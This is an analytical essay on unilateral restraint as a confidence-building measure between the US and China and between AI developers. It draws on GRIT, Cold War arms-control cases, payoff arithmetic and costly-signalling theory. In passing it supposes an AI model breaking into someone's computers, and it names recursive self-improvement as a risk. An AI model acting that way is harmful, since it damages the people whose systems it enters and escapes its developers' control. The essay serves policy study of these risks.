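# Unilateral restraint as confidence building in AI competition between the United States and China and between AI companies

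## What unilateral restraint is and what it is meant to achieve

Unilateral restraint means giving up or delaying something one could do, without first getting a promise from the rival. States have tried it with weapons, and AI companies now say they are trying it with AI models. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, announced that it had delayed training its next Claude model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026) reports that he wanted other AI companies to delay too. Google, meanwhile, kept releasing new models. On 18 November, Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) presented the company's fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks, according to the count in The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.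 Google was not responding to Anthropic's delay, which became public twelve days later, but its releases illustrate the competition a company faces when it holds back.

Anthropic and Google are both frontier developers, companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first, longest and most expensive stage of building a large model, in which the model learns patterns from huge amounts of data. Further training, testing and adjustment of the model's behaviour come afterwards, so delaying pretraining tends to delay those steps too. Amodei wants the industry to adopt what he calls pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

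Amodei's main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors, which then do the same. Models cannot yet do this without human intervention, he wrote, but they could become "capable of it in the near future" (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). This prospect also makes waiting riskier. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that a small initial lead in AI might compound into a much larger one. If so, six weeks could matter much more than they would between two firms improving at a steady rate.

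### What does not count

In a treaty, each side makes its promise in exchange for the other's. In a conditional pledge, one party promises to hold back only if named rivals do the same, so it risks little if they refuse. Unilateral restraint is riskier because the first mover holds back before knowing whether rivals will follow. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay by Amodei (2026), includes both conditional and unilateral proposals in its three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments, including authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which, unlike the other two, does not need partners.

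A pause after an accident gives a rival little evidence of how a company would behave when nothing was wrong. A company that stops work because its model has just broken into someone's computers is responding to an emergency. Amodei took care to distinguish Anthropic's delay from this kind of pause, saying that no incident had prompted it and that the company had acted "proactively", though this is the company's own account of its motives.

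Obeying the law does not count as unilateral restraint either. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recounts Anthropic's announcement on 7 April that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release it publicly. In June Anthropic released a version with safeguards, Claude Fable 5. Three days later the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access, and it withdrew the model. From outside, the two decisions looked much alike because each left the public unable to use a model. But only the April decision was restraint, since in June Anthropic was complying with an order.

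Real cases are often less clear than this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times circumstances compel it in ways that are not obvious. A company short of chips or staff could also present an unavoidable delay as a principled one.

Patell and Guest use "restraint" more narrowly, to mean a strategy in which the United States decides not to threaten its adversaries' existence even if it gains AI that would let it do so. The wider definition covers this restraint in using a capability as well as restraint in building one, such as Anthropic's delay.

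### Why rivals who would rather slow down still race

A security dilemma is a situation in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side feel less safe. Anthropic's Mythos model shows how this can happen with AI. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model to find and repair security flaws in their own systems, and the programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, it included no Chinese institutions, and Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. The participants saw this as defence, but from Beijing's point of view, an American company had a tool for finding weaknesses in everyone's software, including China's, and was sharing it only with organisations outside China.

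Xiao, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that talk of a race encourages policymakers to mistake even defensive or precautionary measures for offensive ones. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) expects leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing to assume that it is sacrificing safety for speed. An article on China-US Focus also treats trust as the obstacle, arguing that both governments understand the risks but may not trust each other to act with restraint.

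A little arithmetic shows how far doubt alone can carry two rivals. Suppose that each would most like both to slow down, and give that outcome 4 points. Racing while the other slows is worth 3, both racing is worth 2, and slowing while the other races is worth 1. Let *p* be the probability, in one side's estimate, that the other will slow down. Then:

- slowing down is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*
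- racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Slowing down is the better choice only if *p*, the probability that the rival will slow down too, is greater than one half. Below that, both sides will race even if both sincerely prefer a joint slowdown. The exact threshold depends on the made-up numbers in this example, but both sides can end up racing without either being greedy or reckless. Restraint has the most to offer in this situation, because a first step raises *p* if the rival believes it.

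If the top two values switch places, so that racing against a rival that slows down is worth 4 and a joint slowdown is worth 3, the expected value of slowing down is 1 + 2*p* and that of racing is 2 + 2*p*. Racing is then the better choice whatever *p* is. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance alone does not help, because the rival would race even if it were certain that the other side was slowing down.

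Much of the disagreement over AI restraint is about which set of numbers is right. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a view, influential above all in the United States, that outrunning the adversary is the decisive objective and that states should therefore minimise any rules that might slow their own developers. This view matches the second set of numbers, as does President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the slogan to dispute it, arguing that at most one party could win such a race and that nothing guarantees it would be the United States. Others question the value of *p*. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China has a record of taking the benefits of trade agreements while blocking their enforcement, so AI rules would hold back the United States more than China.

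The most extreme outcome of the dilemma is war. Patell and Guest consider a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep doing so. They are not at all sure that AI could provide one. But a government that believed its rival was about to get one might be tempted to strike first, even if the belief was wrong.

Between companies, the fear is the more ordinary one of losing market share and investors' money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a race for both and points out that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei called for everyone to slow down.

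### What the first mover hopes for

Confidence-building measures are steps short of a treaty that are meant to lower a rival's fear or uncertainty about one's intentions. Their purposes include preventing hostilities, averting escalation and building mutual trust, according to UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office. Governments have set up direct lines for nuclear crises, invited foreign observers to military exercises that might otherwise have looked threatening, and exchanged data on troop movements. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) makes clear that such measures may be unilateral. Governments can change or drop them more easily than treaties, which also makes them quick to start.

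Unilateral restraint can serve as a confidence-building measure, but an unusually demanding one. OpenAI and a research group at Berkeley hosted a workshop that proposed seven such measures for AI, including crisis hotlines, incident sharing and joint exercises, but none that limits what anyone may build (Shoker et al.). Such limits would be hard to secure because, the participants wrote, states are even less likely to limit their own capabilities without guarantees that their adversaries will do likewise.

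A side that restrains itself first usually hopes its rival will reciprocate with restraint of the same kind or of comparable value. If one side delays a model, for example, the rival might delay one of its own or let inspectors in. *Overview Of Existing Confidence Building Measures As Applied To Cyberspace* lists reciprocity among the features that the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe associates with successful measures. In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood based a plan called GRIT on reciprocity, in which one side makes a series of small, announced concessions that invite a response.

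Sheehan proposes an alternative to restraint that spreads by exchange. In what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country reduces the risks of its own AI because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Talks would give each country confidence that the other understands the technology and its dangers, without requiring it to believe in the other's good intentions. Sheehan would reject Chinese safety measures offered only in return for looser controls on chip exports, because he thinks half-hearted safety work done as a concession would fail anyway. On this account, a first mover should not wait for the other side to reciprocate, and perhaps should not even ask it to.

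Amodei relies on a third mechanism, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. This is his own account of his own company. He concedes that the mechanism works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz argues that a company that leads in order to set an example draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to safer practices. He believes the example falls well short of what safety requires, which would make the trade a poor one.

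Finally, restraint can give researchers more time to make AI safe. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Now, he argues, an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting models to act as intended) could greatly reduce the risk. But this benefit shrinks if nobody follows, because a company that slows down alone can make its own models safer but doesn't delay anyone else's.

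### Four kinds of move

1. Declaring a limit. In 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither, as MacCarthy and Schonander observe, made his country's policy depend on the other's.
2. Withholding a finished model, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026.
3. Slowing development, as in the postponed pretraining.
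4. Opening oneself to inspection. Anthropic's commitment of September 2026 was to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access inside a company close to that of an employee.

These four moves differ widely in how much they restrain the party that makes them. A declaration may change nothing at first. A developer that withholds a model can still use it, perhaps to help build the next one. Only slowing development holds back capability itself. A party that accepts inspection gives up secrecy, and the main value of inspection may be that it lets others check the other moves. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

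Any act of restraint raises four questions: whether the rival believes it, whether the rival can verify it, how much ground the first mover loses, and whether the rival gains by matching it. A commitment is credible, in the sense Patell and Guest use, when adversaries expect the state to keep it. Credibility is hard to establish because an aggressive state could make the same promise while it waited to grow stronger. Verification depends on the kind of restraint. Anyone can check whether a model is on sale, but few outsiders can check that a training run has not begun. Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are only a few months apart and that the American lead over Chinese models is usually no more than six to twelve months. A six-week delay therefore uses up a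 larger share of a company's lead over its American rivals than of its lead over Chinese ones. Losing ground can make restraint more convincing, unless the first mover falls so far behind that no one cares what it does. Even a rival that believes the commitment may not match it if it can take the customers the first mover has lost.

### Companies and states

A company has to answer these questions for its investors. Anthropic had been on the stock exchange for less than a month when it announced the delay, and its shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, according to The Straits Times. One morning's trading is little evidence of how patient shareholders would be with a longer wait. Antitrust law also restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, so two firms that jointly promised to slow down could get into legal trouble where one firm acting alone would not.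 Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

States can make agreements with each other, but they answer to voters and depend on armed forces. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the breach seemed to benefit the United States. Leaders also change, and a successor may not share the goals of the leader who made the promise. Military advisers have to plan for an enemy who does not hold back. Shoker and colleagues note that France's Defence Ethics Committee advised continuing research on autonomous weapons in 2021, partly to counter what an enemy might develop.

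A rival also cannot always distinguish AI companies from their government. The American government buys AI from companies that promise restraint, and it can order them to restrict foreign access to a model, as it did with Anthropic in June. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers understood AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The military researchers consistently connected the company's capabilities with the power of the American state. Observers who make this connection may well mistake a company's restraint for government policy, or discount it because the government has promised nothing.

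## Small announced concessions: the method and its record

Osgood designed GRIT for two governments that would each prefer the other to move first. The arms race had grown without negotiation, as each side answered the other's weapons with more of its own. Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, quotes the political scientist Mulford Sibley asking whether unilateral steps could do as much for peace as they had done for war. Osgood thought they could. According to the magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), he called his plan "an arms race in reverse".

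He had modest steps in mind. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961) reports that he told Harvard students the United States might make its early-warning system work in both directions, to show that it did not intend to strike first, and might also withdraw from some of its foreign bases. Neither step would have left the country defenceless.

### Osgood's rules

1. Announce the step before taking it, and present it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension. Otherwise the rival may not notice it, or may put it down to a budget cut.
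2. Invite a response. The rival then knows that an answer is welcome, and has a reason to give one that it can explain at home.
3. Carry out the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything. A first mover that stops to wait for a promise has gone back to the standoff it was trying to end.
4. Choose a step the rival can check. A government that already suspects a trick will not take its opponent's word.
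5. Keep the power to retaliate. Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), describes steps small and reversible enough not to endanger American security, yet large enough to convince the adversary that something had really changed. It can be hard to find a step that is both.
6. Persist for a considerable time without an answer, even if tension rises elsewhere. The rival may need months to decide, and it will probably discount the first concession anyway.
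7. If the rival answers, take a larger step. The first mover accepts more risk only as the rival gives it grounds to.

Osgood also wanted the initiatives to be sincere, to range over many fields, including science, trade and law, and to be hard to predict before their announcement. Unpredictability keeps an opponent from preparing its dismissal in advance. He later became more cautious. Bidgood's *Just GRIT and Bear It* (2021) notes that the ten criteria Osgood set out in 1980 put much more emphasis on protecting the first mover against a rival that defects.

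### How GRIT differs from tit-for-tat

Tit for tat is a strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the other side's last move. Player's *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat* reports that it was the most successful strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran. It requires no announcements, and it answers every hostile move immediately.

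If both sides are already racing, tit-for-tat keeps them racing, because each side copies the other's last move. A GRIT player breaks the pattern by cooperating first and continuing to cooperate for a while even if its rival doesn't.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, the GRIT player loses one point compared with racing in each unanswered round (1 instead of 2) and gains one in each round of joint slowdown (3 instead of 2). It therefore takes three answered rounds to make up for three unanswered ones. But the rival gets 4 points in each unanswered round and would get only 3 by joining in. If it expects the restraint to last whatever it does, it should keep racing. Osgood's sixth rule therefore depends on the fifth, because persistence has to end at some point and the rival has to know that it will.

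### GRIT in the laboratory

Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, tested GRIT with volunteers. Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent whose moves the experimenters had programmed. There were four programmes:

- GRIT, which stated a general intention, announced its specific choices and retaliated to some extent when the player exploited it
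- a competitive strategy, which used announcements to deceive
- tit-for-tat, without any words
- a control, which cooperated half the time

GRIT drew the most cooperation from both groups and individuals. The group result matters because cabinets and company boards are groups, and earlier research had found groups less conciliatory than individuals. In the last ten rounds, however, all four programmes cooperated every time without announcing anything, and by the end GRIT's advantage had disappeared. Announcements seem to have drawn cooperation sooner, but steady cooperation without them eventually drew as much, even from an opponent that had been lying a few rounds earlier.

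The wording of an announcement also made a difference, and one experiment gives some evidence against making pledges conditional. In *Styles of Announcing Conciliation* (Lindskold and Finch, 1981), 48 people played 30 rounds against a simulated opponent that cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and every time in the last ten. After round ten, some players received a note that said, in effect, "If you cooperate, I will." Others received a note that said "I will cooperate" and explained that this was how both would get the most points. A third group got no note. Both notes drew more cooperation than no note, but the unconditional promise drew more than the conditional one, particularly in the last ten rounds, when the opponent was easiest to exploit.

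For *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, Betz (1991) told 80 players that their game represented an arms race and gave them six choices instead of the usual two. GRIT again produced more cooperation than tit-for-tat, especially when the GRIT player communicated, but players also took advantage of it more often. Communication made them less likely to deceive the GRIT player. Betz concluded that the strategy might need changes to protect its user.

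None of these players could hide a move for years, as a government can. The payoffs in a repeated game usually stay the same, whereas GRIT deliberately raises them. Bidgood cites an objection by Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of trust between states, that good behaviour over small steps does not guarantee good behaviour over large ones, and that the temptation to cheat grows with each round.

### Kennedy and Khrushchev, 1963

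On 10 June 1963, President John F. Kennedy announced in a speech at American University that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production five days later. The Soviet Union also agreed not to test in the atmosphere while the two sides negotiated a treaty, and within ten days of the speech they had agreed on a hotline between their capitals. The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed that summer. Bunn also lists reciprocal reductions in defence budgets, in the production of nuclear material for weapons and in the troops facing each other in Central Europe.

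By autumn the exchange was slowing. In a study quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought it had gone better than Washington was comfortable with. Khrushchev had begun to make offers of his own, and Kennedy's administration had to either answer them or spoil the new mood. West Germany was objecting, and an election was coming. The treaty allowed both countries to test underground.

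It is doubtful that Kennedy was following Osgood. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book, and Bidgood found it listed twice in Kennedy's papers, once as a gift from a man in Michigan. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

The Cuban missile crisis had already frightened both governments eight months before the speech. In the speech, Kennedy announced that Moscow, London and Washington had agreed to hold talks on a test ban. The hotline agreement followed within ten days, which suggests that officials had done much of the work beforehand. The halt to testing probably hastened a deal that both leaders already wanted. Nobody had been negotiating over bombers, so if Khrushchev made the bomber decision because of the speech, it is better evidence for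 GRIT than the test ban is.

### The moratorium Washington did not match, 1985–87

On 28 July 1985, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to President Ronald Reagan that his country would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States stopped testing too. He announced the moratorium publicly the next day. He renewed it several times and kept to it until another American test in February 1987. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during those 19 months.

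Gorbachev had announced his step, invited an answer and persisted for a long time without one, as Osgood advised. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, uses American records to explain why his moratorium did not work. Many of Reagan's officials distrusted any moratorium without verification, because Khrushchev had declared one in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later. Some also believed that the Soviet Union had conducted an unusual number of tests just before it stopped. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and wanted to keep the Americans from catching up.

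The United States was then building a new generation of nuclear weapons, while Soviet modernisation had slowed, so a joint halt would have hindered Washington more than Moscow. Some officials suspected that Gorbachev's real target was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for defences against missiles. They may have been partly right, since a Soviet paper from 1986 describes how limits on testing could hold back American work on directed-energy and space weapons.

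The way Gorbachev announced the moratorium did further damage. He told the public at almost the same time as he told the White House, and Jack Matlock, later the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the Soviets did this when they expected no agreement. Washington also hurried to publicise its own offer, inviting Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada, before Gorbachev made his announcement. The Soviet news agency dismissed the offer as a distraction.

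Yet experts from the two countries met six times between July 1986 and July 1987 to discuss testing. In 1988 they visited each other's test sites and measured explosions together, and in 1990 both governments ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of tests. Bidgood and Revill give the moratorium some credit for reviving the subject. But Reagan had proposed exchanging visits to test sites as early as 1984, so the outcome was closer to what Washington had wanted before the moratorium than to what Gorbachev was asking for.

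### Bush and Gorbachev, 1991

The most impressive exchange began on 27 September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, take its strategic bombers off alert and cancel several missile programmes. He committed to these steps regardless of what Moscow did, but asked it to take several parallel ones.

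Gorbachev answered eight days later. He said he would eliminate nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and tactical missile warheads, remove tactical nuclear weapons from ships, and take heavy bombers and 503 intercontinental missiles off alert. He also promised not to test nuclear weapons for a year. Bush announced more cuts on 28 January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, did the same the next day.

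Both governments had other reasons to act. In July, they had signed a treaty cutting their long-range weapons. In August, hardliners had held Gorbachev captive for three days in a failed coup, and Bush worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. Much of what the two leaders gave up was also expensive and no longer much use to them. Bush had a deficit to reduce, and the navy already wanted to get rid of the nuclear missiles on its surface ships. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, privately called one of the cancelled missiles "a terrible program". The Soviet economy was collapsing, and a party official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles.

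Even so, the first step made a difference. Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary that many senior officials doubted the American offer and had to be talked into answering it. Several of the Soviet measures matched Bush's requests almost item for item, and Moscow is unlikely to have produced that list that week without his speech. The reciprocal cuts also have a lasting weakness, because the two countries never put the ones to short-range weapons into a treaty, and no legally binding limits on those weapons exist today.

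### Biological weapons, 1969

President Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would renounce biological weapons, confine its research to defence and dispose of its stocks. It began destroying the stocks in July 1971 and converted the programme's facilities to other uses. The Soviet health minister accepted an invitation to visit one of them.

Nixon gave up little when he renounced biological weapons. His scientific advisers had told him that the weapons were slow, unreliable and of little use on the battlefield. He still had a large nuclear arsenal, and he kept his chemical weapons, which the military valued more. Public anger over tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam also gave him a reason to make some gesture.

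The Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. In August 1970 American diplomats saw signs that it might accept a separate ban on biological weapons, and a year later the two governments presented identical drafts of what became the Biological Weapons Convention. Bidgood and Revill believe that Nixon's decision helped bring this about. But Britain had proposed a separate ban in 1968, and both superpowers cared more about the nuclear talks, which they hoped such a ban would help.

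The Soviet Union, one of the convention's main drafters, signed it in 1972 and then broke it for about twenty years. It secretly enlarged its own biological weapons programme, much of it under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. More openness might not have helped. Sergei Rogov, the head of a Russian institute that studies the United States, later said that the Soviet military would not have believed the Americans whatever proof they offered. Nixon's renunciation is hard to blame for the Soviet programme, which began long before 1969, but it did nothing to stop the programme either. The treaty did not include inspections, which might have exposed the programme.

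### Restraint without an answer from the main rival

In April 2022 the Biden administration promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, which leave debris in orbit. More than thirty countries have made the same promise, among them Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Australia and France. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have ever destroyed a satellite in such a test. The last three have not made the promise, so the countries that followed the United States gave up a kind of test they had never conducted.

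The promise has still gained support, including a UN General Assembly resolution in December 2022 and endorsements from 54 companies in 17 countries. Sarah Erickson, in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, hopes that repeated resolutions and industry support will make the promise a norm. In the same annex, Tong Zhao, who studies Chinese nuclear policy, argues that Moscow and Beijing now resist a sensible measure more when Washington proposes it than when a third country does. He thinks the United States should let other countries lead, preferably those of the Global South, and give up the credit.

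In 2019, as the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles was collapsing amid American accusations that Russia had violated it, President Vladimir Putin promised not to deploy any in a region until American ones appeared there. The United States showed no interest in discussing this moratorium until early 2022, and Russia ended it in August 2025. The Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich believes that the moratorium slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat. He also acknowledges the suspicion that Russia lacked the industrial capacity to deploy many missiles anyway, in which case the moratorium restrained it very little.

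### Did the concession produce the response?

Gorbachev's two moratoria on nuclear testing are the closest thing to an experiment with this method. In 1985 he stopped testing, but the United States continued. He stopped again in October 1991, and Yeltsin later extended the halt. The physicist Frank von Hippel says that this time the Soviet step prompted a bipartisan bill in Congress. The bill became law on 2 October 1992, and the United States has not tested since.

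The same leader took the same kind of step twice, so the step alone cannot explain the difference. By 1991 the Cold War was over and the Americans had largely finished their new weapons. But good relations had not ended American testing on their own, and Congress still needed a reason to act. A concession seems to work best when it prompts a rival to stop something it has little left to gain by continuing.

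Bidgood and Revill similarly suggest that unilateral initiatives may be more viable once weapons development has levelled off, and that a fair amount of trust must already exist for the rival to read the signal correctly. The second condition would be a problem for GRIT, which Osgood designed for enemies with no trust at all. They are cautious about generalizing from their three cases, all of them American or Soviet. They cannot tell, for example, whether Bush succeeded in 1991 because of his telephone call to Gorbachev, their good relationship or the size of his offer.

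They would also amend Osgood's first rule. He wanted public announcements that the opponent could not predict, but they advise talking to the rival privately first, so that it does not see the step as propaganda. The 1985 episode supports this advice. Public notice is still useful for reaching legislators and voters, and in 1992 the response came from Congress.

### When the thing restrained is software

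Osgood's fourth rule is much harder to follow with AI models than with weapons. Other countries can detect an underground nuclear test with seismographs, and a government can burn a stock of anthrax in front of visitors. But an AI model is a file, so there is no stockpile to count, and deleting one copy proves little because the owner can keep another.

Biology is the closest precedent for AI, because the same laboratories can make vaccines or weapons. Christopher Park, also in the annex to Bidgood and Revill, doubts that openness could ever show that a country has no biological weapons programme. He would accept more limited disclosures, such as how a government trains its troops and who reviews its secret research. An AI company could similarly disclose who decides whether a training run goes ahead, even if outsiders could not confirm that no run was under way.

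The other difficulty is the speed of AI development. Gorbachev could wait 19 months for an answer because nuclear programmes take years. An AI developer that held back for 19 months could lose its whole lead, while a delay as short as Anthropic's may end before a rival has decided whether to respond. Osgood also assumed that a small concession would stay small, but recursive self-improvement would make that doubtful.

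A pause in training is also easy to reverse, which makes it safe for the company that pauses. But Bidgood and Revill recommend steps that require sacrifice and are hard to undo, because those are the ones that persuade.

For governments, the first concession need not involve AI. Freeman (2025), in *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations*, lists steps that Washington and Beijing could each take alone. Restating support for a peaceful settlement over Taiwan and making surveillance flights more predictable are among the easier ones for Washington. Seeking an agreement on military AI is among the harder ones, because it would go against years of American policy on technology exports. She also points out that the United States and China lack the rough parity and the memory of the Cuban crisis that pushed the Cold War superpowers towards restraint. AI development has not levelled off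 either, so a first mover today would, like Gorbachev in 1985, be asking its rival to stop while there was still much to gain by continuing.

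## What makes restraint believable

The Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests in 1985 gave Reagan's officials little evidence of Gorbachev's intentions, because the Soviets would also have stopped if they had simply finished their tests.

Promises have the same weakness, only worse, because a government gives up nothing by making them, whether or not it means to keep them. Patell and Guest give private diplomatic assurances as a standard example of such "cheap talk". They think it has some value, since a rival that hears American officials stress the same aims year after year may come to see them as slightly less threatening. But few governments would rely on such assurances if their survival were at stake.

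A costly signal is an act that reveals an actor's intentions because an actor with other intentions would lose too much by doing it. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in the 1970s, with education as his example. A degree can help employers pick out able workers even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that less able people find it harder to get. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a signal can persuade even if an honest sender loses little by sending it, as long as a dishonest sender would lose a lot.

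### How far a move should shift a rival's belief

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the first mover is trustworthy and a 70% chance that it is exploitative. Suppose also that trustworthy actors make a certain move 80% of the time and exploitative ones 20% of the time. Out of 100 such actors, 24 of the 30 trustworthy ones and 14 of the 70 exploitative ones would make the move. A rival that sees the move should therefore raise its estimate that the first mover is trustworthy from 30% to about 63% (24 out of 38).

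If exploitative actors copy the move 70% of the time, 49 of them will make it alongside the same 24 trustworthy ones. The probability is then 24 in 73, or about 33%, barely more than before. This is Bayes' rule, which is easier to use with odds:

odds after the move = odds before × (chance that a trustworthy actor makes it ÷ chance that an exploitative one does)

The ratio in brackets is 4 in the first case and about 1.14 in the second. For a promise that everyone makes, the ratio is exactly 1, so the rival has no reason to change its mind.

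In the first section's example of two rivals who would both rather slow down, each needed to be more than 50% confident that the other would slow down. A rival that starts out 30% confident gets above 50% only if the ratio is above 7/3, which requires exploitative actors to copy the move less than about 34% of the time.

When an actor takes a series of steps, as Osgood recommended, the ratios multiply. Two moves with a ratio of 4 would raise belief from 30% to 87%, while it would take seven of the easily copied moves to pass 50%. These figures are optimistic because they treat each move as independent evidence, and an exploitative actor that copied the first move will probably copy the next one for the same reason.

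Refusing to move is also evidence. In the first case, only 6 of the 62 actors that refuse are trustworthy, so the estimated chance that such an actor is trustworthy should fall from 30% to about 10%. A good test therefore puts pressure on every actor that has not taken it.

People who argue about real cases often disagree about how readily a cynic would have done the same thing. DGI's *The Deferral Trap* reports that when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos, it still published a 244-page account of the model. Marcus notes in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the company's valuation then jumped, and that two months later the model was apparently no longer too dangerous to release. He has not shown that the announcement caused the jump. But if calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful it is, a company that cared only about money might well do the same, and the ratio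 would be close to 1.

### Four ways to pay

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon described two kinds of costly signal, sunk costs and tying hands. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more by classifying signals by when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on the sender's later actions.

| | The sender pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on what the sender does later |
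|---|---|---|
| The sender pays now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| The sender pays later | Installment costs | Tying hands |

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found examples of all four in AI.

**Tying hands** means setting up a penalty for oneself if one later breaks a promise. For example, a company might publicly promise to test its models. The promise adds no burden if the company keeps it, but the company loses some of its reputation if it doesn't. This works only if the company cannot easily withdraw the promise. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe, but Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that it dropped this commitment in February 2026.

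**Sunk costs** can't be recovered, whatever the sender does next. CSET gives large investments in testing facilities as an example, and the weeks Anthropic gave up by delaying its next model are another. But a developer may want the facilities anyway. Patell and Guest make this point about research on getting models to follow written rules, which is weak evidence of special goodwill because it is in every developer's interest.

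**Installment costs** fall due in the future. They might include years of verification, or a system for tracking how data centres use their AI chips. The CSET study also counted Anthropic's delayed release of its first chatbot, Claude, as an installment cost. The company held Claude back until a competitor had released something similar, and gave up the revenue it could have earned in the meantime. Quek observes that a sender can often stop incurring these costs, in which case it may need to tie its hands as well.

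**Reducible costs** are costs that the sender pays at once but can partly recover by doing what it said it would do. Quek's example is a state that builds bomb shelters. The shelters are expensive, but they would reduce the state's losses in a war, which makes its threat to fight more believable. For AI, CSET suggests investing in models whose workings people can interpret. A developer that really intends to release only models it understands will recover some of that money, because the research makes the promise cheaper to keep.

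Quek compared the four in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and that the signal had cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". For sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands, a cost of 2 made the threat no more credible than a cost of 0, but a cost of 10 made it much more credible. Reducible costs made the threat more credible at both 2 and 10.

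The results are discouraging for anyone hoping to win trust with small sacrifices. But the participants were judging threats rather than reassurances, in a scenario that gave no history and named no countries. The reducible cost was also unusually generous, because the country recovered all of it by going to war. In an earlier experiment by Quek, people were equally likely to back down whether or not the other side had sunk costs.

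### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

A state that offers restraint wants to convince its rival that their goals don't conflict. Yoder argues that this is possible but systematically harder than convincing a rival that their goals do conflict, as a state that threatens war tries to do.

Restraint is harder to believe when a state's power is growing, because the state may be behaving well only for as long as others can punish it. Its threats become more credible, though, because it will be more willing to fight later.

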